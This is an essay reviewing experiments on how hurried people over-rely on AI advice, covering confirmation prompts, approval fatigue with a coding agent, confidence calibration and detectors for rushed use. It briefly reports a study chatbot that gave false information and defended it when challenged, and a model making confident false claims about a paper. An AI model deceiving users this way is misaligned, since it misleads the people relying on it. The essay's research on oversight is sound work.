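In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 online participants to review AI drafts for five writing tasks, along with the plan behind each draft. They planted a fault, such as a missing step, in three of the plans, and each fault carried over into the draft. Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind one step. Others had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". The paper describes no deadline.

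People who identified an assumption accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was clear (p = 0.008), but neither differed clearly from the group with no exercise. Participants nevertheless found the what-if question more helpful, so users' opinions are a poor guide to which prompt to choose.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, seems to contradict the first. In the raw figures, people who identified an assumption were the most accurate group, but in the adjusted analysis their odds of an accurate verdict were 0.45 times those of people who did no exercise. People were also more accurate on faulty plans in the adjusted analysis, but less accurate on them in the raw figures. Both reversals would make sense if the adjusted analysis had counted wrong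 verdicts instead of right ones, which would mean that identifying an assumption helped. As published, the experiment supports choosing one question over the other more strongly than it supports asking either.

Another approach is to leave part of the explanation for the user to work out. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. But *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that partial solutions are less effective than complete ones. This agrees with the maze experiments, where a fully drawn route made errors easy to see. The summaries of these studies do not mention time pressure. Someone in a hurry might take longer to finish a partial explanation than to read a complete one.

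### Warning recruiters about errors

A written warning before the work begins takes almost no time, so it might suit busy people better. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested two such warnings on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who played recruiters. In each of two tasks, participants used a dashboard with AI ratings to choose the best five of ten applicants. The AI overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had not recognised. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

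One group read that similar systems had made errors and read an instruction to check all relevant information. Another read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. A control group got only basic instructions.

In the first task, people warned about errors opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 in the control group. In the second, they spent more time on the applicants' interview transcripts. But they did not choose better applicants. They averaged 4.39 correct choices out of five in both tasks, while the control group averaged 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. The warned group still rated its own decisions more highly. The notice about responsibility had no clear effect on checking or choices, much like the attempt to make pilots feel accountable in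 the 1998 cockpit experiment.

The task was easy enough that extra checking could improve choices only slightly. Across all groups, people who opened more pages chose better applicants, but this may be because careful people do both. Kupfer and colleagues gave participants at most ten minutes per task to imitate a busy workplace. The recorded times add up to an average of about seven minutes, so the limit probably put little pressure on most people. The same warning might not have led recruiters with only three minutes to open more pages.

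### Friction under a deadline

Friction can reduce overreliance in people who are short of time, though few experiments have tested this. In the most direct test, the alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, timed participants who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation overrelied 15 percentage points less than those who saw the recommendation first (p = 0.04). Buçinca and colleagues found a drop of about the same size.

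Answering first also slowed hurried people down more, adding 14 seconds per alien with timers but only three without. Unhurried people seem to have worked through the puzzles whether or not they had to answer first. Hurried people who saw the recommendation first saved time by doing less of the work, and having to answer first removed that saving.

In 20 minutes with timers, a participant who gave their own answer first would treat about 22 aliens instead of 29, with similar accuracy. If an inferior medicine counts as half right, that would mean about five fewer correct treatments and 2.4 fewer wrong ones. Answering first would therefore be worthwhile only if a wrong treatment did more than about twice as much harm as a right one did good. That might be true when an emergency doctor prescribes a dangerous drug, but not when they prescribe a mild painkiller.

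The essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues is a similar reason for caution, because people who had to start without the chatbot did badly when they had only ten minutes.

One finding from Swaroop and colleagues suggests that giving advice only on request carries a risk, though they did not test this directly. Without timers, people who got a random mix of conditions overrelied more on recommendations shown before they answered than people who always saw them at that point (p = 0.001). Researchers call this a scarcity effect. Withholding advice on some cases could therefore make people trust it more on others. The effect disappeared with timers, perhaps because overreliance was already high.

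The puzzles were also new to everyone, and Swaroop and colleagues point out that participants may have been thinking deliberately throughout. Friction might be more useful to a pharmacist approving the fortieth routine prescription of the day, who is more likely to be working from habit but may also have stopped noticing the friction by then.

### Why people stop reading prompts

A person who has dismissed a hundred confirmation prompts without harm may dismiss the next one without reading it. This is habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps happening without consequence, and in medicine it is known as alert fatigue. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that people give to language models, cites work suggesting that cognitive forcing can worsen automation bias and contribute to alert fatigue among physicians.

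People may stop reading confirmation prompts because they no longer notice them, or because they have learned that reading them is rarely worth the time. The second reason follows from the inequality for when a check is worthwhile, because the chance of an error is tiny if nearly every prompt concerns something safe. People in a hurry would probably stop reading sooner.

In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students saw at most a few alerts. When the system correctly warned them about a harmful medicine, they overrode the warning in only 8.3% of scenarios, but they also obeyed most of the false alerts. Students had to give a reason to reject an alert, but not to remove the medicine. Friction that applies only to rejecting advice makes it easier to obey, whether or not the advice is right. A hospital with frequent false alerts could therefore have some staff who obey alerts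 without checking them and others who dismiss them without reading them.

Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs software, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these prompts led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

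Most commands are probably safe, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. A better measure is how often people stop a command known to be dangerous. Hyrax, a software website, reports that people testing Claude Code blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and did not get worse over a session.

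The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation, although tiredness could also contribute. But even at the start, testers let through about five in six dangerous commands, so habituation cannot be the main reason for the misses. Many testers may have been unable to tell from a command's text that it was dangerous. If so, showing fewer prompts would help only a little unless each prompt also made the danger easier to see.

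Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual commands with little scrutiny. Another explanation, compatible with the first, is that people often want to change a plan even when it contains no error, while a single command is usually fine.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for its individual and team plans, instead of asking the user each time. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption, and the figures that favour the change come from the company. Still, a reviewer who misses 86% of dangerous commands is a weak safeguard, and one under a deadline is unlikely to do better.

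### Fewer and more specific prompts

In a hypothetical example, a coding agent asks a programmer to approve 200 commands a day, one of which would cause damage that takes two hours to repair. Reading a command properly takes a minute and reveals the danger 90% of the time. Reading one prompt saves an average of 1/200 × 0.9 × 120 minutes, or 0.54 minutes, which is less than the minute it takes. The programmer has good reason to approve commands without reading them, since reading them all would take more than three hours.

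Now suppose the agent asks about only the ten riskiest commands, and the dangerous one is among them. Reading each prompt saves an average of 10.8 minutes, so it is worth doing even under a deadline that makes the programmer's time ten times as valuable as usual. If the ten included the dangerous command only 80% of the time, a programmer who read every prompt would still catch it 72% of the time.

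The other terms in the inequality also suggest how to write a prompt. A prompt that names what to check makes the check faster and more likely to find the error, whereas "Are you sure?" does neither. A prompt that states the consequence, such as "this deletes the customer records, and there is no backup", lets a person with time for only one check choose the one that matters most. For the pharmacist, the button would lock only for drugs with dangerous interactions, with the relevant entry already open, and routine prescriptions would have no prompts.

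When a tool shows fewer prompts, people may take the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing is wrong, as students in the prescribing experiment seem to have done. A programmer who sees ten prompts a day may stop looking at the other 190 commands. Showing fewer prompts is still better if the programmer was clicking through them anyway, but it is worse in a workplace where people still had time to read them.

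## Showing uncertainty and making answers quicker to check

A coding agent can limit its prompts to the ten riskiest commands only if it can identify them. Similarly, a person who has time to check only a few of many answers needs to know which ones to check. An assistant could help them choose by showing how likely each answer is to be wrong, and a percentage takes about a second to read. A developer can also make each check quicker, for example by showing the pharmacist the relevant line of the drug reference beside the answer.

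### Calibration

An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose a calibrated assistant answers 60 questions with 95% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. Three of the 60 answers and 16 of the 40 will be wrong. Someone with time to check 40 answers should check the less confident ones, which contain 16 of the 19 errors. Forty answers picked at random would contain only about eight.

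An assistant that gave 81% confidence for all 100 answers would also be calibrated, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which ones to check. Confidence helps with that decision only if it is lower on wrong answers than on right ones, and it can help even if all the numbers are too high.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example of overconfidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to choose unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and estimate its chance of solving each one. Its estimates averaged 62% across 87 problems, but it solved only 10% of them. It did better on the problems it rated most likely, solving four of the 17 it gave at least a 75% chance and only five of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use the estimates to decide which problems to try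 first, but not to judge the chance of success. These were forecasts about very hard problems, so they may be a poor guide to a model's confidence in everyday answers.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) used questions closer to office work, asking six companies' leading models 41 questions each about invented financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol was typically about 98% confident and right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 did better. When it had only the relevant documents, its most confident answers averaged 94.5% confidence and were right 94.8% of the time. When irrelevant documents were mixed in, the figures were 93.5% and 88.9%. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, which would make the models look more overconfident than they were.

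ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score. This is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses among four options with 25% confidence expects a score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the guesser. The score also rewards getting more answers right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

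Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score on those questions, but in a chart-reading test by Sánchez it averaged 97.8% confidence and was right 84.3% of the time. A developer would therefore need to measure calibration on the kind of work users do.

Models may also contain better estimates of their own accuracy than the ones they state. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), their internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but this signal is almost unrelated to their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

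### Wording, numbers and highlights

Even a well-calibrated estimate helps only if people respond to it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers included a confidence level, expressed as a label, as a percentage or through confident or hesitant wording. The researchers varied the confidence level independently of whether the answer was correct.

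On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. On average, people were still fairly convinced by answers with a low-confidence warning. Participants had to look at the answer for at least 30 seconds and had no decision to make, so the experiment is weak evidence of what hurried people would do.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured the decisions 192 people made on eight hard medical questions. Participants saw answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong, and could follow links or search the web before deciding. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and others uncertain words highlighted in red.

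| Uncertainty display | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% |

Highlighting words made people agree with the model more often, by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. None of the displays clearly changed accuracy. The researchers kept the model's own estimates, which were often overconfident, so the result applies to displays a developer could easily build rather than to ideal ones. The highlights were also based on the probability of each word, which can be low because the model could have chosen a synonym.

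Other experiments have had better results. Warren and colleagues cite one in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. Small changes in wording can also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues describe earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did.

### Choosing uncrewed vehicles

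Poor calibration cannot explain every disappointing result. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested confidence labels that were accurate by design. In the study, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. An automated aid recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time. For half of the missions, a fuller display showed how the aid had calculated its recommendation, including the conditions it had factored in, such as rain.

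About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They knew that these labels meant it was right 90% or 60% of the time.

| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Basic display | 86% | 72% |
| Fuller display | 91% | 73% |
| No confidence labels | 88% | 73% |
| Confidence labels, all missions | 89% | 72% |
| Advice marked "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% |
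| Advice marked "highly confident" | 91% | 64% |

The fuller display raised overall accuracy from about 82% to 86%, almost entirely because students followed more of the correct advice. Confidence labels had no clear net effect, although students paid attention to them. Students took longer over advice marked "somewhat confident" and rejected it more often, whether it was right or wrong. When wrong advice was marked "highly confident", they rejected it less often than students who saw no labels. This hardly affected the average because only a fifth of the wrong advice had that label.

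Confidence information did help pilots in an earlier icing experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, but the aid in that experiment was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low. Pilots could therefore do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice, as some did. When low-confidence advice is right 60% of the time, the same strategy rejects more right advice than wrong.

### Graded alarms and competing tasks

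Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that confidence information may matter more when people have other work to do, because they feel they have less time to verify advice. They point to experiments by Wiczorek, Manzey and colleagues in which people responded to alarms while doing another task. People did better with graded alarms, which had a middle level such as "potentially too high", than with ordinary alarms, which had two levels, such as "ok" and "too high".

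Two later studies limit that finding. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey let people check alarms against further information while handling other tasks. When the researchers made this information harder to consult, graded alarms had no advantage over ordinary ones.

Both results make sense if people use graded alarms to choose which checks to make. Graded alarms should then help most when a person has time for some checks but not all. Someone who can check everything doesn't need to choose, while a person with no time to check has to accept or reject each alarm without looking. Showing uncertainty may therefore do little to help very hurried users unless the checks are also quick.

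### Confident wrong answers

The most serious weakness of uncertainty displays is that they give no warning when a wrong answer has high stated confidence. Across the six models that Sánchez tested with irrelevant documents mixed in, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more. A provisional regrading reduced this to about 50%. Someone who checked only answers with confidence below 80 would have missed about half to 72% of the errors.

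Some tools estimate uncertainty by generating several answers to the same question and measuring how much they differ. According to *SpanUQ* (2026), this measure is lowest when a model confidently repeats the same false claim every time. *SpanUQ* also warns that readers may assume unhighlighted text has been checked. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues interpreted high confidence this way: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

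Whether flags help overall depends on how much people would have checked without them. Suppose an assistant gives 200 answers, ten of them wrong, and flags 20, including five of the wrong ones. Suppose also that users check only the flagged answers and catch every error in the answers they check. A hurried user who would otherwise have checked 20 answers at random now catches five errors instead of an average of one, but a careful user who would have checked all 200 catches five instead of ten.

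The hurried user can do better still by considering how much harm an error would do. A flagged answer has a 25% chance of being wrong, and an unflagged one about 2.8%. The unflagged answer is therefore worth checking first if an error in it would do more than nine times as much harm as an error in the flagged one. For the pharmacist, an unflagged answer about a dangerous drug interaction may be worth checking before a flagged one about a skin cream.

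A developer could lower the threshold to flag more errors, but this would also flag more correct answers. Users might then start ignoring the flags, as they do with frequent confirmation prompts.

### Explanations that reassure

An explanation could expose a confident error by showing the faulty step. The fuller display in the uncrewed-vehicle experiment showed such steps. For instance, if the aid had left rain out of its calculation, the rain symbol was missing. But students rejected wrong advice hardly more often with this display than without it, so they seem to have used the explanation mainly to confirm good advice.

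People may also rely on an explanation instead of checking the answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, people who saw a diagram of the model's reasoning searched the web less and followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information. One person who saw the diagram said they had not verified the answers because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". The diagram group followed wrong answers no more often than the others did, perhaps because links and searches had not helped much with such hard questions.

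*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* describes a similar effect in another vehicle task. Participants could check the aid's advice with a calculator, but lost some money each time they used it. Those who saw more of the aid's reasoning used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate.

Results from clinicians are mixed. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, asked 23 of them whether to admit patients who had cancer and COVID-19. The clinicians made five decisions with only a model's recommendation, then five with a recommendation and an explanation. The explanation did not clearly improve their trust in the model or their understanding of it. It seemed to reduce automation bias in some clinicians, but it made others rely more on the model and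 look more for support for what they already believed. Only one case in each set had a wrong recommendation, which is too few to measure the explanation's effect on errors. Before the test, 22 of the 23 said they wanted to know how uncertain the model was.

It is unclear whether people read explanations when they are short of time. Tatasciore and Loft infer from their experiment with 12-second and 25-second limits that time pressure affects how people process a detailed display, but their results do not show what people looked at. In the later experiment without added time pressure, students who saw the fuller display decided about a second faster, even though they had more to read. The display may have saved them some calculation, or they may have glanced at it and felt reassured.

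A better test would hide each explanation behind a button, vary the deadline, and put an obvious mistake in some of the explanations. Researchers could then see whether people opened the explanations and, if they did, whether they caught the mistakes.

### Sources, highlights and lists

Linked sources let a user check an answer against something other than the model's own account, but following a link takes time. The person who took high confidence to mean an answer had been verified also told Warren and colleagues that they would probably not check a source when "in a rush". Interviewees preferred to see the relevant excerpt beside the claim. Such an excerpt could cut the pharmacist's two-minute search to a few seconds, provided it is genuine and covers the right pair of drugs.

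Putting evidence next to an answer can help people find errors. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) reports that people detected more of a language model's false statements when they could see web search results. They also thought less of the model once they knew it was inaccurate, which gives developers a commercial reason not to show this evidence.

Checking an answer more quickly can also mean checking it less well. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students had up to two minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a problem was right. Some students saw highlights linking facts in the question to the places where the answer used them.

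| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Right answers judged right | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers judged wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% |

A rough calculation from how much the students varied suggests that the decline on wrong answers is probably real, while the gain on right ones could be chance. If both effects are as large as measured and the model is right 95% of the time, highlights in 1,000 answers would lead people to reject about 54 fewer right answers, accept about nine more wrong ones, and save about four hours. That is a good trade for arithmetic homework. For prescriptions, it is a bad trade if accepting a wrong answer does more than about six times as much harm as rejecting a right one, unless the time saved outweighs the extra harm.

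These highlights marked facts that the answer had used, which made it look well supported. A short list of likely errors instead directs attention to what might be wrong. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts assessing a model's answers about academic papers rarely noticed invented citation details unaided. One did so only because the errors involved the expert's own name. Five experts found such details when they had a list of error types to look for, but this was in a second round of evaluation, so practice may have helped too.

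Marking an assistant's changes to a document saves the user from comparing two versions line by line. But a user who reads only the marked changes will miss any error the assistant failed to correct.

Quick checks can falsely reassure people if they cover only the parts of an answer that are easy to verify. While preparing the paper, Sánchez asked Fable 5 about the experiment and got accurate tables of results along with three false claims about the paper and its design. Someone who checked only the numbers would have found no errors. This was one incident, but it illustrates why each claim needs its own source.

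### Automatic tests

Automatic tests take the least of the user's time. Khaitan and colleagues had the model's proofs translated into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The user can then rely on the computer to check the reasoning, but still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question.

The model solved 11 of the problems that were open when it made its forecasts, but that remaining check still matters. Two of its answers exploited the absence of conditions that the researchers had left out, so they were correct for the questions as written but did not solve the problems that mathematicians had meant to pose.

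To find such mismatches, the researchers had one language model translate each formal statement back into English and another compare the translation with the original. In an earlier draft, this check found one statement missing a condition and another missing part of its conclusion. A busy user who knew the subject well enough to notice a missing condition could make the same comparison by reading two short statements instead of a whole proof.

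## Should an assistant detect rushed use and respond to it?

Delays, confirmation prompts and source excerpts help some users and hinder others. A developer could use them selectively by building an assistant that changes its behaviour when it detects signs of haste. Suppose the hospital pharmacist types "quick one, six left before handover", looks at the answer for four seconds and approves the prescription without opening the drug reference. Software could record all of this, but whether it should act on it depends on how well these signs predict an unchecked error and how much the response burdens the people it interrupts.

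### What looks like haste

An assistant that responds to rushed use would record signals, infer from them that the user is rushed and not checking, and respond, for instance by showing the relevant line of the drug reference or briefly locking the approval button. The inference could be wrong, because every signal also has innocent explanations.

| Signal | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| The user mentions a deadline | The deadline is hours away, or a colleague will check the work later |
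| The user accepts an answer within seconds | The user is an expert, the question is easy, or the answer matches what they already thought |
| The user opens no sources | They know the subject, or they check in a book or another program |
| The user types fast or makes many typing errors | They always type that way, are using a phone, or are writing in a second language |
| It is late, or the session has lasted for hours | They work nights, or they left the window open over lunch |

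Researchers have used some of these signals to measure reliance. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) mentions studies that recorded how fast people accepted an AI suggestion and how long they looked at it. Combining signals helps less than it would if they were independent, because they often share a cause. When a question is easy, people accept the answer quickly and leave the sources closed, so seeing both is not much stronger evidence than seeing one.

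People also differ in their normal pace. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) object to fixed rules such as offering help after 30 seconds of inactivity, because the same pause can mean that one person is stuck and another is just reading. They had 32 people answer general-knowledge questions while sensors recorded skin conductance and mouse movements. A model tuned to each person predicted when they needed help, and a language model then offered an explanation. Accuracy was 62% with this help, compared with 41% when help was mistimed or randomly timed. The share of cases in which the system missed a need for help fell from 50.9% to 22.9%.

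That system detected struggle rather than haste, and someone who approves a prescription in four seconds may feel no difficulty. Tuning a detector to each person would also make a pharmacist who rushes every day look normal.

A user whom the assistant correctly infers to be rushed may still be checking as much as usual. The countdown did not make pathologists abandon correct judgements more often. The sleepless students in Berlin opened more readings than the rested ones, so a detector that treated a late hour as a sign of carelessness would have flagged the more careful group.

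### How well behaviour reveals overreliance

Reported accuracy is highest for extreme behaviour. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, trained a classifier on the timing and size of insertions in writing and programming sessions. They simulated people who hand over everything, using sessions in which AI text made up 90% to 98% of the document, arrived in one to three blocks, and was only lightly edited. The classifier detected nearly all of these sessions and misclassified one of 1,447 real writing sessions and one of 219 real programming records as wholesale pasting.

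A much simpler rule, which flagged any burst of more than 511 characters, caught 97% of the simulated writing sessions and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the real ones. But if one session in 100 involved wholesale pasting, even this rule would flag about 27 of every 1,000 sessions, only ten of them correctly. Real people may also behave differently from the simulation. A detector that uses only timing would miss someone who retypes the AI's text at a steady pace and would flag someone who drafts in another program and pastes the result.

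The classifier was poor at separating sessions with ordinary AI use from those with very little. This weakness matters more for rushed work, where people may accept many small suggestions without thinking. In the writing sessions, 93% of the characters that the AI inserted remained in the final document. Some writers may have judged each suggestion carefully, while others may have accepted them all without thinking, and Davalos and Zhang note that timing alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

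*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for subtler signs of overreliance and checked them against planted errors. The 77 participants used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave false information and defended it when challenged. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing and copying. The researchers grouped short stretches of this activity by similarity and looked for groups whose participants had kept many or few of the errors.

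In the trip-planning task, people who overrelied copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who overrelied less did so one to three times, and sometimes edited the result. They also tended to read the task closely at the start. In the equipment-ranking task, some of those who overrelied switched between the chatbot and the task three or four times in ten seconds, looking up each item as they went.

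People who take their time can still overrely on an assistant. In the ranking task, nine people paused for a long time and then wrote to the chatbot again, often to question its answer, yet they were among those who overrelied most. One said that after they discussed their disagreement, the chatbot "convinced me". A detector that counted their pauses and follow-up questions as checking would have missed them.

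Every participant had 15 minutes per task, so the study cannot show which patterns come from haste. The researchers point out that difficulty, low motivation or inexperience could produce the same behaviour, and that they had too little data to build a predictive model. Several patterns appeared in only one of the three tasks, so a detector trained on people planning trips might fail on people writing summaries.

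A difference between groups can also be too small to classify individuals. Padmakumar and colleagues' offloading score was clearly higher on average for programmers with one hour than for those with four. A rough calculation from the published significance level suggests that a randomly chosen programmer with one hour would score higher than a randomly chosen programmer with four about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

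### Testing users with wrong answers

An assistant could test for overreliance directly instead of inferring it from speed. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) reused the alien-medicine puzzles and added "probe questions", on which the AI's recommendation was deliberately wrong. All participants worked against on-screen timers. After two probes, a model could tell with 92% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, whether a person was in the half of the group that overrelied more. Adding response time, overall agreement with the AI and personality scores did not improve the prediction.

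The overall rate of overreliance was measured in the same ten minutes as the probes and seems to include them, so the 92% figure may overstate how well the method works. The result still gives reason to doubt speed as a signal, because speed added nothing once the researchers knew how people handled two wrong answers. Easy probes worked better than hard ones, possibly because almost anyone would follow a wrong answer to a hard question.

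People who overrelied reported putting in less effort and feeling less pressure, although the difference in pressure was clear only in the first of two experiments. If this pattern holds elsewhere, an assistant that waits for users to say they are under pressure will miss many who need a warning.

Probes are hard to use in real work. A hospital could not let an assistant recommend a dangerous drug to see whether the pharmacist noticed, unless the software blocked the order and revealed the test at once. Airport baggage screening already uses a similar method. A chatbot that used probes would also give false answers to people who had asked for true ones, and a user who closed the window early might never see the correction.

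### A thousand sessions

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sessions, each user asks an assistant for one answer, and 100 of the users are rushed and do not check it. A detector flags 80% of those 100 sessions and wrongly flags 15% of the other 900. This produces 80 + 135 = 215 flags, of which 37% are correct. If 5% of answers are wrong, the 80 correctly flagged sessions contain about four wrong answers.

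Suppose each flag leads to the two-minute check in the drug reference, which finds 70% of errors, and people in the other 900 sessions were checking anyway. The 215 checks take 430 minutes and catch 2.8 errors, or about 154 minutes per error. Requiring the check in all 1,000 sessions would take 2,000 minutes and catch 3.5 errors that would otherwise get through, or about 571 minutes per error. This fairly crude detector therefore cuts the checking time per error caught by almost three-quarters.

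Three changes to the example make the detector look worse. If a rushed user's minute is worth four ordinary ones, the time spent per error prevented rises to the equivalent of about 325 ordinary minutes. If only 20 of the 1,000 sessions are rushed and unchecked, the detector raises 163 flags, of which 16 are correct, and those 16 sessions contain less than one error. The third change is to assume that waiting can itself do harm. The check prevents 2.8 errors in the 80 correctly flagged sessions, so if a two-minute delay did as much harm as a wrong answer in more than 3.5% of them, the users would have been better off without the check.

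How accurate a detector must be depends on the response it triggers. Displaying the relevant line of the drug reference next to an answer delays a wrongly flagged user by only a second or two, so false alarms hardly matter, but the developer might as well display it for everyone without a detector. Detection is useful only for responses that are too disruptive to impose on everyone, and a detector for those needs to raise few false alarms.

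### What adaptation has achieved

Adaptive automation, which predates language models, originally meant giving people more help when they were busy. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults steer a simulated plane, watch gauges and manage fuel. In repeated ten-minute blocks, a computer took over one of the three tasks and then gave it back. People steered more accurately while the computer handled another task, and they watched the gauges better when it steered or managed fuel. These benefits faded with practice. The researchers found no lasting decline in performance when people went back to doing everything themselves.

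Adaptive automation was meant to reduce people's work when they were busiest. A rushed user who asks a chatbot for help is choosing to hand off work in a similar way. An assistant that responds to haste by adding work does the opposite of what adaptive automation was meant to do.

In a 1996 study by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants flew three 30-minute simulated sessions while automation monitored the engine. At first, they missed most of the automation's failures. In the middle of the second session, some of them had to monitor the engine themselves for ten minutes. Once the automation was back on, they caught more of its failures than a group that had never taken over.

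In one group, everyone took over at the fixed time, while in another, only those who had been monitoring poorly did. Both versions improved monitoring, so the benefit did not depend on measuring each person. A pharmacy could apply the same idea by having staff handle some prescriptions without the assistant during a quiet hour, which would require no detector and add no work at a busy time. No one has tested whether ten minutes of practice would help someone monitor a chatbot's answers.

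In their second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues used two probes to sort 526 people by whether they overrelied on the AI, and gave each group the kind of help that had suited similar people before. People who overrelied got no recommendation when the AI was uncertain, and otherwise saw its recommendation before answering. The rest mostly saw recommendations before answering, even when the AI was uncertain, because earlier participants like them could spot a wrong answer and learn from it.

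| Assistance | People who overrelied: accuracy compared with the AI's | Seconds per alien | Everyone else: accuracy compared with the AI's | Seconds per alien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the person's group | +3 points | 32.5 | +5 points | 50.6 |
| Matched to the other group | −3 points | 37.5 | +8 points | 39.8 |
| Recommendation always first | −3 points | 31.0 | +9 points | 43.5 |
| Random mix | −10 points | 39.1 | +9 points | 48.6 |

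Personalised help clearly improved the accuracy of people who overrelied. It made no clear difference to accuracy across all participants, and it slowed down the more careful people.

The table also suggests that sorting people may have been unnecessary. If everyone had received the assistance designed for people who overrelied, those people would have scored 3 points above the AI and the more careful group 8 points above it. These scores are at least as good as those from personalising, and the more careful group would have taken 11 seconds less per alien. However, the study's design favoured this policy. The simulated AI counted as uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong, so people receiving this assistance never saw a wrong recommendation. No real assistant can hide only its errors, and with realistic uncertainty, sorting people might matter more, or the whole gain might shrink.

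Early changes in assistance also affected how the careful people worked. Those who kept getting a random mix of assistance learned to verify the AI's recommendations and followed wrong ones only 18% of the time. Those who switched to personalised assistance after about six minutes followed wrong ones 41% of the time. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that this second group had too little time to learn to verify. An assistant that keeps changing its behaviour could therefore interfere with the checking habits it is meant to protect.

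*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports better results from adapting to a person's trust in the AI at a given moment, though trust is different from haste. The assistant offered reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Inserting pauses when trust was high also reduced overreliance.

Measures to improve how people rely on AI have had mixed results in the wider field, so expectations should be modest. In the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, such measures helped in seven, made reliance worse in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the experiments tested novices, who may respond to an assistant's warnings differently from people who use it at work every day.

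### Who gains from an intervention, and who pays

People are poor judges of their own lapses, which is a strong reason for an assistant to step in. One AI user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues admitted that when busy they might check nothing without realising it. Someone in that state will not ask for a warning or turn one on, but might well have wanted one if asked on a quiet day. An assistant could therefore let users decide in advance how it should treat them when they are rushed. That would respect their choices better than ignoring haste or responding to it uninvited.

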